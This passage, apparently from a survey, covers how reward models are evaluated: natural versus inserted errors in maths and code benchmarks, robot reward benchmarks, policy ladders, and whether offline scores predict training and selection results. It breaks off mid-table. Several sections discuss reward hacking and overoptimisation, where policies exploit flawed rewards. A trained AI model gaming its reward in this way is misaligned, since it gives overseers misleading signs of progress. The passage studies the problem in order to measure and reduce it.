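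Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) built *ProcessBench*, a public example of sampling first and labelling afterwards. They had 12 openly available language models solve mathematics problems, from grade-school exercises to olympiad questions. They then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers, and experts marked the earliest wrong step in each solution, if they found one. The errors in the resulting 3,400 test cases are natural, but the cases come from many policies and so are not on-policy for any particular one.

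### Why the positives must come from the policy too

If the positives are expert demonstrations and the negatives are policy outputs, a reward model can separate them by who produced them rather than by whether they are right, as happened with the caption scorer described earlier. Taking both the right and the wrong outputs from the same policy removes this author shortcut.

It is also a mistake to assume that every policy output is worse than the expert's. *Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) uses labels that make this assumption for training. Its method, RARO, samples K new answers per question as the policy changes and trains a critic to identify the expert's answer. The paper notes that a critic judging single answers can only guess once the policy matches the expert, and it reports unstable training. RARO therefore has the critic compare two answers and lets it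 declare a tie.

In a test, such labels would penalise a good reward model. Suppose the policy answers 70% of questions correctly, and a reward model scores only correctness. It ranks the expert higher in 30% of pairs and ties in the other 70%, so it scores 65% if ties count as half. A reward model that only detects the expert's style scores 100%. If the policy improves to 90%, the same reward model that scores correctness drops to 55%.

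Mixing several policies brings back the author cue, because weaker models write more of the wrong outputs. In the grade-school part of *ProcessBench*, the smallest Qwen2 model wrote 37 faulty solutions and 4 correct ones, while Qwen2.5-72B wrote 2 faulty and 21 correct. A rule that gave each solution its model's more common label would classify 68.5% of the 400 solutions correctly. It couldn't locate the errors, as the benchmark requires, but it would do well on a test of whether solutions are right or wrong.

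Other cues can remain even with a single policy. On the hardest problems in the benchmark, faulty solutions average 8.6 steps and correct ones 7.4. Part of this gap may arise because harder problems lead to longer solutions and more errors. Comparing outputs for the same prompt removes that part, but testers still need the length control.

### Labelling costs and unusable prompts

Zheng and colleagues hired annotators with doctoral-level mathematical expertise and gave them reference solutions. Three experts examined each solution. If they disagreed, more joined, up to five in total, until three gave the same answer. About 30% of solutions were dropped, nearly all because no three experts agreed. These figures imply at least 16,000 separate judgements for 3,400 usable cases. The dropped solutions may include some of the hardest, which would make the remaining test easier.

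An answer checker is far cheaper but misses faulty reasoning that reaches the right answer. Among solutions with correct final answers, the experts found errors in these shares:

| Problems | Solutions with a faulty step |
|---|---|
| GSM8K, grade school | 3.5% |
| MATH, competition | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH, olympiad | 51.8% |

These faulty steps don't matter for a reward model that judges only answers, but if the model judges reasoning, an answer checker would mislabel about half of these positives on the hardest set.

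Prompts where all outputs are right, or all are wrong, supply no comparisons. If each output is right with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that a prompt is usable is

$$1-p^K-(1-p)^K.$$

| Chance that an output is right | Usable prompts, K = 8 | Usable prompts, K = 64 |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 99.2% | almost 100% |
| 95% | 33.7% | 96.2% |
| 99% | 7.7% | 47.4% |

As a policy improves, the test narrows to the prompts that are still difficult for it. This alone may lower accuracy, so testers should also report the share of usable prompts.

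The result also applies to only one version of the policy. If accuracy changes in the next round, the cause may be the reward model, the policy's new mistakes or both. Running the current reward model on the earlier outputs and labels as well helps the tester tell these causes apart, so both should be kept. Cai and colleagues also keep all past answers, but they mix them into later training so that the critic does not get worse at judging them.

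### Inserted and natural errors in reasoning

Comparing results on *PRMBench*, which has inserted errors, with results on *ProcessBench*, which has natural ones, gives some idea of whether models rank similarly on both kinds of error. The table shows eight models tested in both papers. The first five are process reward models, and the last three are general language models instructed to look for errors.

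| Model | Inserted errors, PRMBench | Natural errors, MATH problems | Natural errors, all of ProcessBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-7B | 47.0 | 29.5 | 31.5 |
| RLHFlow-Mistral-8B | 54.4 | 33.4 | 28.4 |
| RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B | 54.2 | 33.8 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-1.5B | 61.1 | 48.0 | 36.4 |
| Skywork-7B | 65.1 | 53.6 | 42.1 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 63.6 | 78.7 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4o | 66.8 | 63.6 | 61.9 |
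| o1-mini | 68.8 | 88.9 | 87.9 |

The scores use different formulas, so their levels are not comparable. Song and colleagues take a weighted sum of the F1 for correct steps and the F1 for faulty ones. Zheng and colleagues take the harmonic mean of two accuracies, locating the first error in faulty solutions and finding no error in correct ones. On inserted errors, RLHFlow-DeepSeek-8B accepts 95.0% of correct steps but detects only 13.0% of faulty ones. Its weighted-sum score is still 54.2, while the harmonic mean of the two rates is 22.9, close to its score on natural errors.

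For these eight models, scores on inserted errors have a rank correlation of 0.86 with scores on all natural errors, and 0.90 with scores on natural errors in MATH problems, the source closest in difficulty. Scores on inserted errors thus separate weak models from strong ones, but they don't reflect the large differences among the strongest. Skywork-7B is 1.5 points ahead of QwQ on inserted errors but 25 points behind on natural errors in MATH problems. Redundant steps, which only the inserted-error benchmark counts as errors, don't explain this, because the two models also score almost the same on that benchmark's false statements (68.5 and 68.2).

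The position of the errors may contribute. In *PRMBench* the first error comes at step 7.8 of 13.4 on average, whereas natural errors often come in the first few steps. Math-Shepherd and ReasonEval-7B, another process reward model, detected inserted errors better when they came later, so they would score better on a test with mostly late errors.

Song and colleagues also used seven process reward models to choose the best of eight sampled solutions. The models' scores on inserted errors had almost no association with the accuracy of their choices (a Somers' D of −0.05, on a scale from −1 to 1). But accuracy ranged only from 72.7% to 75.1%, so there was little difference between the models for those scores to predict.

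These scores date from 2024 and early 2025 and don't describe current frontier models. *Learning Process Rewards via Reasoning State Propagation* (2026) compares smaller specialised models. Its method, RSP, scored 9.2% higher on natural errors than a supervised reward model trained under the same setup. RSP also beat Qwen2.5-Math-PRM by 4.2% on MATH problems, but Qwen2.5-Math-PRM, which had additional large-scale labels for single steps, still had the best overall score. The 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5-Math-PRM also has the highest score on inserted errors among openly available process reward models, at 68.2.

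### Inserted and natural bugs in code

McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues at OpenAI made a similar comparison in *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024). Their model, CriticGPT, writes comments on the faults in a program instead of scoring it, but like a reward model, it has to find errors.

Paid contractors created the inserted bugs by editing code written by ChatGPT, then described each bug as if they had found it in a review. They also checked that an existing critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, although the researchers didn't strictly enforce this. The natural bugs came from ChatGPT answers that an earlier rater had marked down for a clear fault.

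The inserted bugs were harder for people to find and more severe on average. But the natural set contained only bugs that somebody had already noticed, so it doesn't show that natural bugs are generally easy. To look for unnoticed errors, the researchers ran CriticGPT on answers that a rater had called flawless, most of them not code. When it reported a problem, people who reviewed the answer with its comments found a serious fault 24% of the time. In a separate check without comments, a second rater gave similarly low ratings to 6% of "flawless" answers. The rates have different bases, but they suggest that a set of human-detected errors omits many real ones.

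Contractors preferred CriticGPT's comments to human ones more than 80% of the time on inserted bugs, compared with 63% on natural bugs. A version without the final search step missed far fewer inserted bugs than ChatGPT, but on natural bugs its comments could be less comprehensive than ChatGPT's. McAleese and colleagues attribute this shortfall to its more cautious comments and smaller training budget. Compared with a version of ChatGPT with a similar budget, it had better precision and recall on natural bugs. Most of CriticGPT's training data contained inserted bugs, which probably helped it on the inserted-bug test.

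The inserted bugs did teach something general, however. Critics trained without them did much worse on both kinds of bug.

The researchers also trained detectors to recognise edited code. Small detectors performed poorly, but accuracy rose steadily with size. A tester who checks for editing traces with a small model therefore can't rule out traces that a larger reward model would detect.

### What corruption still does better

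When testers corrupt a correct answer, they know what the error is and where it is. In *ProcessBench*, the first three experts agreed on the location of the first error in only 48% of the faulty solutions from the hardest set, and that figure excludes solutions on which experts never reached agreement. McAleese and colleagues found that raters agreed more often about a comment's quality when they had a description of a known bug.

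A tester who corrupts solutions can also choose the error types. *PRMBench* has 750 to 758 items for each of eight kinds of error, enough to compare a reward model's performance across them. Zheng and colleagues did not ask their experts to name the types of natural errors, because they considered this intractable. With corruption, a tester can also put the same kind of error at step 2 and at step 10 to measure the effect of position alone.

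The two sources work well together because a small natural sample shows which errors the policy makes, and corruption supplies enough examples of each error to test it separately. Results on the natural sample then show whether performance on the corrupted examples carries over to the policy's own errors.

### Real robot failures in RRM-Bench-1K

The robot benchmarks described earlier rely heavily on clipped videos and altered instructions. Liang, Lin and colleagues avoid both in RRM-Bench-1K, which they published with their survey in November 2026. Its 1,117 videos show learned policies running on five types of physical robot across 52 tasks, and every failure happened during the run.

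The videos come from RoboChallenge, a platform that runs policies on standard tasks. The researchers drew 1,500 candidate runs from more than 44,000 for annotators to screen. The benchmark oversamples some decisive kinds of failure because they are rare. The videos also include up to three camera angles of the same run and versions with a narrower instruction. The paper describes 73 runs as over a third of the total, so there are fewer than 219 separate runs.

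Annotators mark when the robot completes, loses or regains each part of the task. A program turns these marks into a task-state score that can fall as well as rise. If the robot puts a book on a shelf and then knocks the shelf over, it loses the credit for the book. Each video also has a separate label for whether its camera view shows enough to judge the task. The view is sufficient in 715 videos, partly sufficient in 374 and insufficient in 28.

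Four suites compare runs that look alike in one respect but deserve different judgements.

| Suite | What the videos share | What differs | What a correct reward does |
|---|---|---|---|
| Action–Effect | Motion that resembles the task | Whether the motion works, such as flipping a switch | Scores the effective run higher |
| Semantic/Ordered Constraint | Competent handling of an object | Whether the object, destination and order are right | Scores the valid run higher |
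| Persistence/Reversal | A result that the robot achieved | Whether the result lasts | Withdraws credit when the result is lost |
| Visibility | The same run | Whether the camera shows the outcome | Expresses uncertainty when the outcome is hidden |

The 27 evaluators are 19 specialised models, seven general vision-language models and Jev 1.14, which returns probabilities over fixed answers. The general models received two types of query. In pair queries, they received two frames one second apart and chose whether the robot had moved closer to completing the task or further away. In sequence queries, they received all the frames and gave a completion percentage for each one.

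The main test checks whether the score moves in the same direction as the task state from one second to the next. Of 17,381 changes in the task state, only 1,702 are falls. Falling F1 treats falls as the positive class, and macro-F1 averages the F1 for rises and the F1 for falls. An unchanged score counts as a miss.

One control always predicts a rise. Because 90.2% of the changes are rises, its F1 for rises is about 0.949 by the formula given earlier. Its F1 for falls is 0, so its macro-F1 is 0.474, higher than that of 9 of the 18 specialised evaluators that used a single camera.

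### Why a clock gets a perfect value-order correlation

The second control returns the elapsed time and ignores the video. It exposes a weakness in value-order correlation, a common measure of robot rewards. For a successful video with score $v_t$ at time $t$, the benchmark calculates

$$\text{VOC}=\operatorname{corr}(v_t,t),$$

and averages this over videos. Any score of the form $v_t=a+bt$ with $b>0$ gets exactly 1, whatever the robot does. The version based on ranks gives 1 to any score that always rises.

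A perfect reward can score lower than a clock on correlation with time. Suppose a robot lifts a cup, drops it, lifts it again and puts it in place, so the true task state at five successive seconds is 0, 0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1. A reward that follows the task state exactly has a correlation of 0.76 with time, while a clock has a correlation of 1.

The next table compares the elapsed-time control with seven evaluators. Endpoint ranking is the rank correlation (Kendall's tau) between final scores and actual completion within each task. The last two rows are general models with sequence queries.

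| Evaluator | VOC | Endpoint ranking | Falling F1 | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | 1.000 | 0 | 0 | 0.474 |
| RoboReward-4B | 0.807 | 0.314 | 0.072 | 0.241 |
| PRIMO-R1-7B | 0.828 | 0.285 | 0.154 | 0.429 |
| Robometer-4B | 0.832 | 0.473 | 0.214 | 0.554 |
| Flora-Rewarder-27B | 0.915 | 0.572 | 0.252 | 0.541 |
| VLAC-Cut-30B | 0.695 | 0.261 | 0.272 | 0.596 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 0.898 | 0.695 | 0.366 | 0.553 |
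| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.929 | 0.646 | 0.354 | 0.624 |

RoboReward-4B, which was trained partly on clipped videos and altered instructions, has a high VOC but an F1 of only 0.072 for detecting falls. It detected 4.4% of the falls, and its five-point grade stayed the same on 73% of the changes.

RoboReward-4B is still useful for filtering complete runs, which requires only one good judgement at the end of each run. When Liang and colleagues ranked runs by its final score and kept the top tenth, 93% of them were full successes, compared with 47% of runs chosen at random. However, the top tenth contains at most 21 runs, so small differences between evaluators on this measure mean little.

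VLAC-Cut has the opposite strengths. It has the highest falling F1 of the specialised evaluators that used one camera. However, it gave half of the 34 failed runs in the first two suites a final score at least as high as the median score of successful runs on the same task. Flora-Rewarder did this for 3% of them, GPT-6.1 Sol for 6% and Robometer for 9%.

How often the general models detected a fall also depended on its cause. Of the 1,702 falls, 863 mark the end of a failed attempt, 704 follow a drop or a failed release, and 54 follow a placement in the wrong location. The models detected falls after drops much more often than they predicted falls overall. After wrong placements, they detected 4% to 35% of falls with pair queries and at most 6% with sequence queries. A drop looks like a setback, but an evaluator has to check the instruction to see that a neat placement in the wrong basket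 isn't progress.

The results for lost achievements are less certain, because all 66 of those falls come from seven runs. Robometer detected 55% of them, and VLAC-Cut detected 15%.

Reducing what the camera showed lowered macro-F1 for 24 of 26 evaluators. On 22 videos with no visible evidence of the task, six of the seven general models still predicted a rise for 55% to 99% of the changes in pair queries. But the prompt made them choose between a rise and a fall, so this result shows the danger of not letting models abstain, but not whether they could have recognised that the evidence was missing.

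### Ranking a ladder of policies

A reward can rank successes above failures and still misrank behaviour of intermediate quality. Wang, Ou and colleagues test for this with the Policy Preference Alignment Coefficient (PPAC). The method takes pairs of trajectories, one preferred and one rejected, that start from the same state. It uses them to build a series of policies ranging from rejected to expert behaviour, then checks whether the candidate reward ranks the policies in that order.

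1. Use the preferred trajectories to estimate $Q^E(s,a)$, the long-run value of taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the expert afterwards.
2. Train the first policy, $\pi_1$, to imitate the rejected trajectories.
3. Create each new policy by shifting probability towards actions with a higher expert value.
4. Choose K policies at roughly even intervals of estimated value.
5. Run each policy from every starting state, and calculate its average total reward under the candidate reward.
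6. Calculate the Spearman rank correlation between these totals and the ladder, and average it over starting states.

The update in step 3 is

$$\pi_{k+1}(a\mid s)\propto\pi_k(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^E(s,a)-\hat V_k(s)}{\alpha}\right),$$

where $\hat V_k(s)$ is the average of $Q^E$ over the current policy's actions and $\alpha$ controls the size of the change. Since $\hat V_k(s)$ is the same for every action in a state, it cancels when the probabilities are rescaled to add up to 1. Repeated exact updates therefore give

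$$\pi_k(a\mid s)\propto\pi_1(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{(k-1)\,Q^E(s,a)}{\alpha}\right).$$

A reward that ranks five policies correctly except for swapping the top two gets a score of 0.9, although it would pass a comparison of the best policy with the worst.

The method assumes that all preferred trajectories come from one expert policy that is optimal under the true reward, and that all rejected ones come from a single other policy. Wang and colleagues prove that exact updates improve the policy at every step under these assumptions, but the guarantee can fail if the estimate of $Q^E$ is inaccurate.

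They tested five reward functions on DoorKey, the grid world described earlier, with five policies, and on HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot, with 20. "Reshaped" means the true reward has extra terms that don't change which policy is best. The pairwise metric is the existing one described earlier.

| Reward function | DoorKey, pairwise | DoorKey, PPAC | HalfCheetah, pairwise | HalfCheetah, PPAC |
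|---|---|---|---|---|
| True reward | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| True reward, reshaped | 1 | 0.98 | 1 | 0.99 |
| Small irrelevant bonus | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Large irrelevant bonus | 1 | 0.48 | 1 | 0.52 |
| Constant or random | −1 | −0.94 | −1 | −0.93 |

PPAC separates the flawed rewards that the pairwise metric treats as perfect, but its scores depend on how the ladder is built. When the researchers built one by adding noise to an imitation of the expert, the reward with the small bonus scored higher on DoorKey (0.91) than the true reward (0.83). When they used checkpoints from another imitation method, both rewards scored 0.98 on HalfCheetah.

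The score of −0.94 for a constant reward on DoorKey is surprising, since a reward with no information should have no correlation with the ladder. A likely explanation is that better policies finish sooner and so collect a positive constant fewer times. If so, a constant penalty per step would reverse the rankings and score about +0.94. That score would be reasonable for this task, because the penalty favours reaching the goal quickly, but the score of a constant reward would then depend on its sign.

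PPAC doesn't require training a new policy for each candidate reward, but step 5 requires running the ladder's policies. This is easy in a simulator, but on a physical robot it means deliberately running some poor policies. The ladder also covers only behaviour between the rejected policy and the expert. A reward that gives a large bonus for something none of these policies does can still score close to 1, even though a policy trained on it might learn to collect that bonus.

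## Whether offline scores predict results in training and selection

Harder negatives and negatives from the policy take more work to collect than crude edits. The extra work is worthwhile only if the resulting scores better predict how well the reward model works in use. To check this, researchers score several reward models offline, use each one to select responses or train a policy, and measure how closely the two sets of results correlate. A study can isolate the effect of the negatives only if it keeps the reward models and the downstream results fixed and changes the test examples. Only a few published correlations come from studies that did this.

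### Sixteen versions of one mathematics test

*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization* (Kim, Kang and colleagues, 2025) evaluates 14 public reward models on 16 versions of a test based on the same 500 mathematics problems. The versions differ in where the right and wrong solutions come from and in how many of each the reward model compares.

The researchers compared the scores with a measure of overoptimisation, which is the tendency of true quality to stall or fall as selection on a learned reward gets stricter. For each problem, a policy wrote 1,024 solutions, and each reward model picked its favourite from samples of increasing size. Let $x$ measure how far this selection moves the output from what the policy ordinarily produces, $f(x)$ the true quality of the picks, and $g(x)$ their learned reward. The degree of overoptimisation is

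$$\gamma=\frac{\int_0^k|f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx},$$

where $k$ is the largest value of $x$. It is 0 if the two curves coincide. Measuring it takes over 500,000 scores per reward model, so a cheap test that predicts it would be useful. The table shows $r^2$, the squared correlation between test scores and $\gamma$, for two policies. When there are several solutions on either side, the reward model gets credit only if every right solution outscores every wrong one.

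| Right solutions | Wrong solutions | $r^2$, Mistral policy | $r^2$, Llama policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | One by GPT-4 before preference training | 0.032 | 0.010 |
| Human | One by a random model | 0.252 | 0.216 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4 before preference training | 0.179 | 0.117 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by Gemma 2 27B | 0.497 | 0.399 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | One by a random model | 0.820 | 0.601 |
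| GPT-4o rewrite | One by GPT-4o, in three styles | 0.214 | 0.068 |
| GPT-4o rewrite | Three by random models | 0.915 | 0.740 |
| Three by random models | Three by random models | 0.943 | 0.841 |

The first row uses the same sources as RewardBench's mathematics set, and its scores predict almost nothing about results. With one wrong solution by a random model, replacing the human solutions with GPT-4o rewrites raised $r^2$ from 0.252 to 0.820 for the Mistral policy. The human solutions average 219 tokens and the machine-written ones 407, so the rewrites removed much of the length cue along with the human style. Scores also predicted results far better with three wrong solutions by different models than with three versions of one solution.

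Neither policy was in the pool that supplied the random solutions, so a test can predict overoptimisation well without on-policy negatives. The study didn't include an on-policy version, which might have done better, or measure how hard each set of negatives was.

Kim and colleagues had earlier found that RewardMATH scores correlated strongly with the results of optimised policies, while RewardBench scores correlated only weakly. RewardMATH differed from RewardBench in both the source of the correct solutions and the number of incorrect ones. The later study tests these changes separately and shows that each helps.

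The best test depended on how the reward model was used. For best-of-N selection, requiring the right solutions to score higher than all the wrong ones predicted results best. For PPO (proximal policy optimisation, a common reinforcement-learning algorithm), averaging over single comparisons worked better. One version of the test had an $r^2$ close to 0.9 for $\gamma$ but only 0.74 for results after PPO, where another version reached more than 0.83. Kim and colleagues conclude that designing a test purely to predict $\gamma$ can backfire. But they ran PPO with only nine or ten reward models per policy, too few to rule out that a difference of this size arose by chance.

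### Responses from the policy and from other models

Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, tested on-policy responses directly. They trained ten reward models on copies of one preference data set, flipping a different share of the labels in each copy. Each model in turn then served as the true reward, with the other nine as flawed approximations. Their outcome measure is the share of the possible improvement that a policy achieves with a flawed reward:

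$$\frac{J(\pi)-J(\pi_0)}{J(\pi^*)-J(\pi_0)}.$$

Here $J$ is the average true reward, $\pi_0$ the starting policy, $\pi$ the policy optimised on the flawed reward, and $\pi^*$ the policy optimised on the true one. If the average true reward is 1 for the starting policy, 2 for the policy optimised on the flawed reward, and 3 for the policy optimised on the true one, the share is 0.5.

The next table shows the rank correlation between pairwise accuracy and this outcome. Only the source of the test responses changes between rows, and the policy is Llama 3 8B.

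| Source of both responses | Best-of-N | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench's original mix | 0.753 | 0.610 |
| Llama 3 8B (the policy) | 0.644 | 0.648 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.680 | 0.580 |
| Qwen2 7B | 0.680 | 0.603 |
| Vicuna 7B | 0.703 | 0.527 |

On-policy responses gave the lowest correlation for selection and the highest for training. The training correlation was only 0.038 higher than with the original mix, which is less than the reported variation of 0.047 around the on-policy figure, so this is weak evidence in favour of on-policy responses.

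The quality of the responses mattered more than their source. The most informative pairs for best-of-N had a mid-ranked positive and a low-ranked negative, while those for PPO had a high-ranked positive and a mid-ranked negative. Wen and colleagues suggest that PPO changes the policy more, so the reward model has to order good responses correctly. They ran PPO without the usual penalty for moving away from the starting policy, which probably increased this effect. These results support harder negatives for training, but not for selection.

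The small effect of the source is consistent with the large differences between Kim and colleagues' tests. The ten synthetic reward models share a base model and differ mainly in random label noise, so they are unlikely to differ much in their preference for human style or short answers. Public reward models do differ in such preferences, and some of them score higher because of this on a test with mismatched authors.

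Increasing the number of responses per prompt from two to five also raised the correlation slightly, from 0.635 to 0.656 for best-of-N and from 0.642 to 0.671 for PPO. For selection, it mattered whether the test prompts matched actual use. Accuracy on mathematics prompts had a correlation of 0.610 with best-of-N results on mathematics, but only 0.145 with PPO results.

### Equal accuracy, different errors

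Wen and colleagues also calculated what accuracy should imply if a reward model's score were the true reward plus independent noise. Suppose both are normally distributed, with variances $\sigma_r^2$ and $\sigma^2$, and let

$$d=\frac{\sigma_r^2}{\sigma_r^2+\sigma^2}.$$

On average, a response that scores 2 points above the mean is then truly $2d$ points better than the mean. The paper calculates the matching accuracy numerically, but it also has a closed form:

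$$\text{pairwise accuracy}=1-\frac{1}{\pi}\arccos\sqrt d.$$

An accuracy of 75% corresponds to $d=0.5$, so half of the apparent gain is real. At 83.3%, three quarters of it is real.

In the experiments, some reward models with similar accuracy departed from this curve. Stricter selection hardly ever lowered true quality under one choice of true reward, but under another, quality eventually fell for nearly all the flawed rewards. This is probably because real errors are not independent noise. If they cluster in one kind of response, selection will pick that kind more often as N grows.

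Errors among the highest-scoring responses matter more than an overall average suggests. *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (2025) objects to comparing mean rewards for this reason and compares whole score distributions instead. For best-of-N, *Whether or Where?* (2026) uses a set of audited examples to estimate how the true quality of responses varies with their score rank, which helps signal when to limit the number of samples.

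The review *Reward Models are Metrics in a Trench Coat* (2025) suggests that overlooked calibration problems may also help explain why benchmark scores and downstream results disagree. Wen and colleagues' data don't support this for a standard measure of calibration error, which correlated only weakly with the outcome (0.173 for best-of-N and 0.063 for PPO).

### Why an accurate reward can train slowly

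Best-of-N depends only on the order of the scores, and Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for it. Reinforcement learning also depends on the size of the differences between scores. Suppose a policy produces three outputs equally often:

| Output | True reward | Reward model A | Reward model B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Excellent | 1 | 0.52 | 1 |
| Fair | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0 |
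| Poor | 0 | 0.48 | 0.2 |

Model A orders all three pairs correctly. Model B gets one of them wrong. For a simple policy with one adjustable parameter per output, the true reward initially rises at the rate

$$\sum_i p_i^2\,(g_i-\bar g)(r_i-\bar r),$$

where $p_i$ is the probability of output $i$, $g_i$ its true reward, $r_i$ its learned reward, and the bars mark averages over the policy's outputs. The rate is about 0.0022 with model A and 0.044 with model B, so the less accurate model teaches 20 times faster at first.

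Multiplying model A's scores by 20 would remove the difference, so Razin and colleagues put all reward models on a common scale before comparing them. Even on that scale, a reward model can distinguish outputs in general but give one policy's outputs nearly equal scores. The researchers prove that the time needed for a fixed improvement is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the average variance of the reward over the starting policy's outputs. If $V$ is 1,000 times smaller, this minimum is ten times longer. Because $V$ depends on the policy, the best reward model for one policy may be a poor choice for another.

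To test the theory, they trained five reward models, varying the share of preference pairs sampled from the policy. They also made a perfectly accurate reward that compressed the differences between scores. The table shows four of the six rewards.

| Reward model | Accuracy on the policy's outputs | Accuracy on other outputs | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% of pairs from the policy | 0.660 | 0.630 | 0.630 |
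| 50% | 0.640 | 0.758 | 0.555 |
| 0% | 0.587 | 0.762 | 0.314 |
| Perfect order, compressed scores | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.111 |

Changing the source of the test outputs reverses the order of the first three reward models. Those that did well only on outputs from other sources trained policies poorly and tended to cause reward hacking, which supports testing on the policy's own outputs. However, variance rises with on-policy accuracy in the first three rows, so the comparison can't separate their effects.

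After one pass through the training data, the gain in true reward had a correlation of 0.834 with variance, −0.283 with on-policy accuracy and −0.507 with accuracy on other outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.940. The negative correlations may not be typical, because they come from only six reward models, one of which was built to be both accurate and slow. High variance alone isn't sufficient. Among four public reward models, training with the highest-variance model increased that model's own scores the most, but the model was inaccurate and did not produce the largest gain in true reward.

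### Preference Proxy Evaluations

Frick, Li and colleagues (2024), in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, object to negatives made by perturbing a good answer or changing its prompt. They argue that such forced errors introduce a bias in how errors look and occur, and don't represent what a reward model scores during training. Their benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), uses two sources of natural responses:

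- 16,038 pairs of responses by 20 language models, with votes from users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare anonymous models.
- 2,555 sets of 32 responses to one prompt, sampled from one of four models and labelled by answer checks or program tests.

For the second part, they discarded prompts whose responses were all right or all wrong and, with some exceptions, those where under 10% or over 90% were right. But response length was still a cue to correctness. On the programming tasks, a baseline called NaiveVerbosityModel, which judging by its name prefers longer responses, chose correctly in 31% of pairs. Reversing its choices would give about 69% accuracy, higher than all but one of the 15 reward models and language-model judges compared.

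Frick and colleagues then used nine reward models to choose training pairs for Llama 3.1 8B. Each reward model ranked 16 responses to each of 8,000 prompts. Its top-ranked response was the preferred one in the pair, and a response of equal or lower rank, drawn by rank, was the rejected one. The policies trained on these pairs with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which needs no further reward scores, so the experiment is partly a test of selection. Chatbot Arena users cast 12,190 votes on the resulting policies and three unmodified models.

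Pairwise accuracy on human votes best predicted the final ranking. Its correlation was 0.77, and judging each reward model by its weaker categories raised this to 0.80. Metrics that ranked the 20 models and then compared the rankings had almost no predictive value. On responses with checked answers, AUROC generally predicted better than other metrics, and mathematics was the most useful subject. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results.

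With nine reward models, the usual 95% confidence interval around the correlation of 0.77 runs from 0.22 to 0.95. A single model can also change a correlation substantially. In the published figures, average accuracy on checked answers has a correlation of about 0.60 with the Arena scores, but this falls to 0.33 without the highest-scoring reward model, Athene-RM-70B. Four of the benchmark's nine creators also worked on Athene. Another reason human votes predicted the outcome well is that the test and the outcome both measure the preferences of Chatbot Arena users.

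The experiment doesn't test the objection to perturbed answers, because it never compares natural and perturbed negatives on the same prompts. RewardBench's negative correlation is weak evidence for the objection. Frick and colleagues chose the nine reward models partly for their high RewardBench scores, so those scores vary little, which limits what they can predict. RewardBench also differs from PPE in its prompts, authors and labels.

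### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) replaced the original benchmark's pairs with one right response and three wrong ones in most categories, so random guessing scores 25% in those categories. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, and the wrong responses come from several sources.

| Category | Prompts | Wrong responses |
|---|---|---|
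| Factuality | 475 | Natural errors, and subtle errors that a model was told to make |
| Precise instructions | 160 | Natural outputs that break a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | Natural outputs with wrong answers |
| Safety | 450 | Answers to requests that the model should decline |
| Focus | 495 | Answers to a slightly altered prompt |
| Ties | 102 | Wrong answers to questions with several right ones |

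Leading reward models scored about 20 points lower on RewardBench 2 than on the first RewardBench. Much of this drop could come from the format alone, which requires a model to rank the correct response above three wrong ones instead of one. A model that ranks the correct response higher in 92% of single comparisons would rank it above all three wrong responses about 78% of the time if its errors were independent. The drop therefore doesn't show how much harder the new negatives are.

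RewardBench 2 scores predicted results well when reward models were used for selection. Malik and colleagues used 113 reward models to choose among 16 responses by Tulu 3 8B SFT, an open language model, on seven other benchmarks. The correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and average results was 0.87. Factuality was the most predictive category. Focus was less predictive, but Malik and colleagues point out that the seven benchmarks don't directly test the skill it measures, so this may not mean that altered-prompt negatives are less useful.

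The 113 reward models behind the 0.87 correlation vary widely in quality, while PPE's nine were all strong, so the 0.87 isn't directly comparable with PPE's 0.77. If the 113 had half the spread in benchmark scores and the same scatter around the trend, the correlation would fall to about 0.66. With a quarter of the spread, it would be about 0.40. A developer choosing among a few strong reward models is closer to these narrower cases. Many of the 113 also share base models or training data, so they provide less evidence than 113 independent models would.

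Benchmark scores predicted training results much less well. Malik and colleagues ran PPO with 17 reward models, starting from a policy that averaged 54.1 on nine tasks. Reward models with low benchmark scores gave worse results, but those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 all raised the policy's average to about the same level, near the 60.3 of a comparable model trained with DPO.

Some of the highest-scoring reward models did worse than this because they and the policy started from different models. For example, results fell sharply when a reward model built on Llama Instruct was used to train the Tulu policy, although both descend from the same Llama 3.1 base model. Training the reward model on different kinds of prompts from the policy's also hurt results, but the starting model had a stronger effect. Malik and colleagues therefore recommend adopting the training recipe of a high-scoring reward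 model instead of the finished model. Someone who correlates scores with training results across reward models with mixed starting points could easily miss this effect, since neither a reward model's score nor the difficulty of the negatives shows whether that reward model suits the policy.

### Robot rewards

For robots, Lee and colleagues found a correlation of 0.83 between reward accuracy and the success of trained policies on three simulated tasks. This result doesn't validate their benchmark's clipped videos and altered instructions, because they measured accuracy on separate simulated episodes graded by the simulator. The reward models were checkpoints of one model at different stages of training, plus the untrained original. Such checkpoints often differ so much in overall ability that many tests would rank them similarly.

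Pooling the tasks may also have affected the figure. *WorldArena 2.0* (2026), a benchmark for models that simulate robots' surroundings, warns that pooling can mix differences between tasks with differences between models, and that shared baselines can strengthen a correlation.

Lee and colleagues also trained policies on a real robot arm with two reward models and with human rewards, and measured success over 20 trials per task.

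| Reward | Error on RoboRewardBench | Moving a toy | Opening a drawer |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (starting policy) | – | 5% | 10% |
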